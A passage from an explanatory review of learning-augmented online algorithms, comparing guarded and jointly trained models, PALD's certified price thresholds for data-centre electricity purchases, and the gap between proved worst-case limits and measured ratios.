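The trusted algorithm, a version of R-OBD, had an average of 1.605 and a worst ratio of 1.73. The unguarded model's figures were 1.067 and 3.26, and EC-L2O's were 1.173 and 2.06. With δ = 1, joint training cut the average cost by 10%, far more than in the film test. With δ = 5, the jointly trained model even had a lower average than the unguarded one, because the guard improved results on the few days the model handled badly.

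Joint training helped most at δ = 1 and hardly at all at δ = 0.6. This makes sense because the model has little to gain from anticipating a guard that is very tight or very loose. A very tight guard largely determines the action whatever the model proposes, and a very loose one rarely changes the proposal.

Two further tests gave less favourable results. In the first, Li and colleagues added random noise to some of the test inputs without retraining the models. With δ = 1 and strong noise in 20% of the inputs, the results were:

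| Method | Average | Worst observed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 1.133 | 9.39 |
| Guarded, trained alone | 1.247 | 2.42 |
| Guarded, trained with the guard | 1.270 | 3.17 |
| Trusted algorithm | 1.605 | 1.73 |

The jointly trained model now had a slightly higher average than the separately trained one. Its worst ratio was also higher at every level of noise tested, although the proved limit is the same for both. A model trained to predict the guard's corrections on familiar inputs may predict them wrongly on unfamiliar ones. Unlike in the data-centre test, the unguarded model still had the lowest average, so adding a guard doesn't always improve the average when the inputs change.

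In the other test, each operating cost became known one step late. With δ = 1, joint training lowered the average only from 1.369 to 1.359, and the worst ratio was 2.48 with or without it. The unguarded model had an average of 1.279 and a worst ratio of 8.42.

### Searching only among certified rules

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to check the whole rule before using it, so that nothing needs to override its decisions later. *Online Smoothed Demand Management* (Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) does this for a data centre that buys electricity at changing prices. The data centre has a battery, some of its work can wait until a deadline, and it pays penalties for abrupt changes in how much it buys or uses.

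Their method, PALD, learns thresholds. In a simplified version without a battery or penalties, a buyer needs one unit of electricity by a deadline, and prices lie between p_min and p_max. Let φ(w) be the highest price at which the buyer will buy more after already buying a share w. The threshold φ never rises as w grows, and it reaches p_min when w = 1. The rule then costs at most r times the optimum if, for every w between 0 and 1,

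∫₀ʷ φ(u) du + (1 − w) · p_max ≤ r · φ(w).

The left side is the most the buyer can end up paying after buying a share w at acceptable prices and the rest at the highest price, just before the deadline. On the right, φ(w) is the lowest the price can have been so far, since any lower price would have led the buyer to buy more. The optimum is therefore at least φ(w).

Suppose prices lie between 10 and 40 and the cap is r = 2. At w = 0 the condition is 40 ≤ 2φ(0), so the buyer must start buying by the time the price falls to 20. A buyer who takes the whole unit at 30 fails the test, because the price could then drop to 10. The best possible ratio here is about 1.72, and to achieve it the buyer must start at a price of about 23. So a cap of 2 lets the buyer wait for somewhat lower prices, and past data can show whether waiting is worthwhile.

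PALD describes each threshold by its values at ten points, joined by straight lines, so the conditions for the full problem become linear inequalities in those values. After each training step, a projection moves the values to the nearest ones that satisfy the inequalities, so the rule meets the cap throughout training. A more elaborate version uses a neural network that takes the time, the month and price forecasts as input and outputs new thresholds for each batch of work. The network's last layer is the same projection, and gradients pass through it during training.

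Lechowicz and colleagues tested both versions on 2024 electricity prices and a record of jobs from Alibaba's data centres. On 1,200 twelve-hour instances with Californian prices, the algorithm with the best possible worst-case ratio cost 1.65 times the optimum on average. Learning a single set of thresholds for each month lowered this ratio by 12.7%, to about 1.44. The neural network lowered it by 32.8%, to about 1.11, and was almost optimal in roughly half of the instances. It also outperformed the other two with larger batteries and longer time horizons than those in its training data. The fixed monthly thresholds were less adaptable. In a version of the problem that penalised straying from a target level of purchases, they caused the algorithm to buy too late when the penalty was well above its training value.

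The training minimised the average of ratios, so these percentages do not measure savings on the data centre's total bill. The cap was also very loose, at five times the best possible ratio. Californian prices in the test ranged from $1 to $524 per megawatt-hour, which even in the simplified problem gives a best possible ratio of about 16.5 and a cap of about 82. A cap that high excludes the worst decision rules but still allows performance far worse than an operator would accept.

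### The objection to consistency

Lechowicz and colleagues reject good consistency as a goal, although most work on predictions would have aimed for it here as well as robustness. They argue that consistency assumes perfect predictions, which do not occur in practice, and that even then it measures only the worst case. If they had to choose, they would prefer good average performance to good consistency.

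They also doubt that a suitable prediction exists for this problem. Even with a perfect forecast of the lowest price, the operator would not know how much to buy at that price, because the amount depends on work that has not arrived yet. A forecast of every price, job and deadline would be enough, but errors in any of them could spoil the plan.

The brittle algorithms described earlier support the first objection, but a consistency guarantee at least proves that the algorithm benefits from a good prediction. PALD's certificate covers only the cap, and the evidence that learning lowers the cost comes entirely from tests. That may be enough for an operator whose future prices resemble past ones. An operator with little past data but a reliable forecast from someone else has more use for a consistency guarantee.

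### Proved limits, measured ratios and assumptions

The proved limits are much weaker than the test results, partly because they must cover inputs that never appeared in the tests.

| Method | Proved on every input | Measured in the main test | Main assumptions behind the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC-L2O | No cap; the bound grows with the model's error | Worst ratio slightly above R-OBD's | Strongly convex operating costs and squared switching costs |
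| LOMAR, ρ = 0.4 | At least 40% of greedy's reward | Worst ratio 0.819 | Known largest reward; requests unaffected by earlier choices |
| RCL, δ = 1 | At most twice the trusted algorithm's cost | Worst ratio 1.29 | Convex operating costs with a known limit on curvature |
| PALD | At most five times the best possible ratio | Ratio of about 1.6 or less in 95% of instances | Known price limits; demand can always be met at its deadline |

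For the battery problem, R-OBD's proved ratio is 3.70, so RCL with δ = 1 has a proved limit of 7.4 times the optimum. RCL's worst observed ratio was 1.29. Its true worst case lies somewhere between 1.29 and 7.4, and the tests can't show where.

On small problems, a computer can sometimes find a policy's true worst case by working out the most damaging response to it. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) does this for policies trained against an adversary that learns alongside them. In two small applications, its neural networks earned 97.5% and 99.0% of the best possible worst-case revenue. On large problems, the adversary used in the test is a trained model, and a better one might find inputs on which the policy does worse.

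The proofs also depend on assumptions that real data can violate. Lechowicz and colleagues raised all prices below $1, including negative ones, to $1 and cut off the highest 0.1% before running their tests. Electricity prices sometimes fall below zero, and PALD's certificate does not cover those hours.
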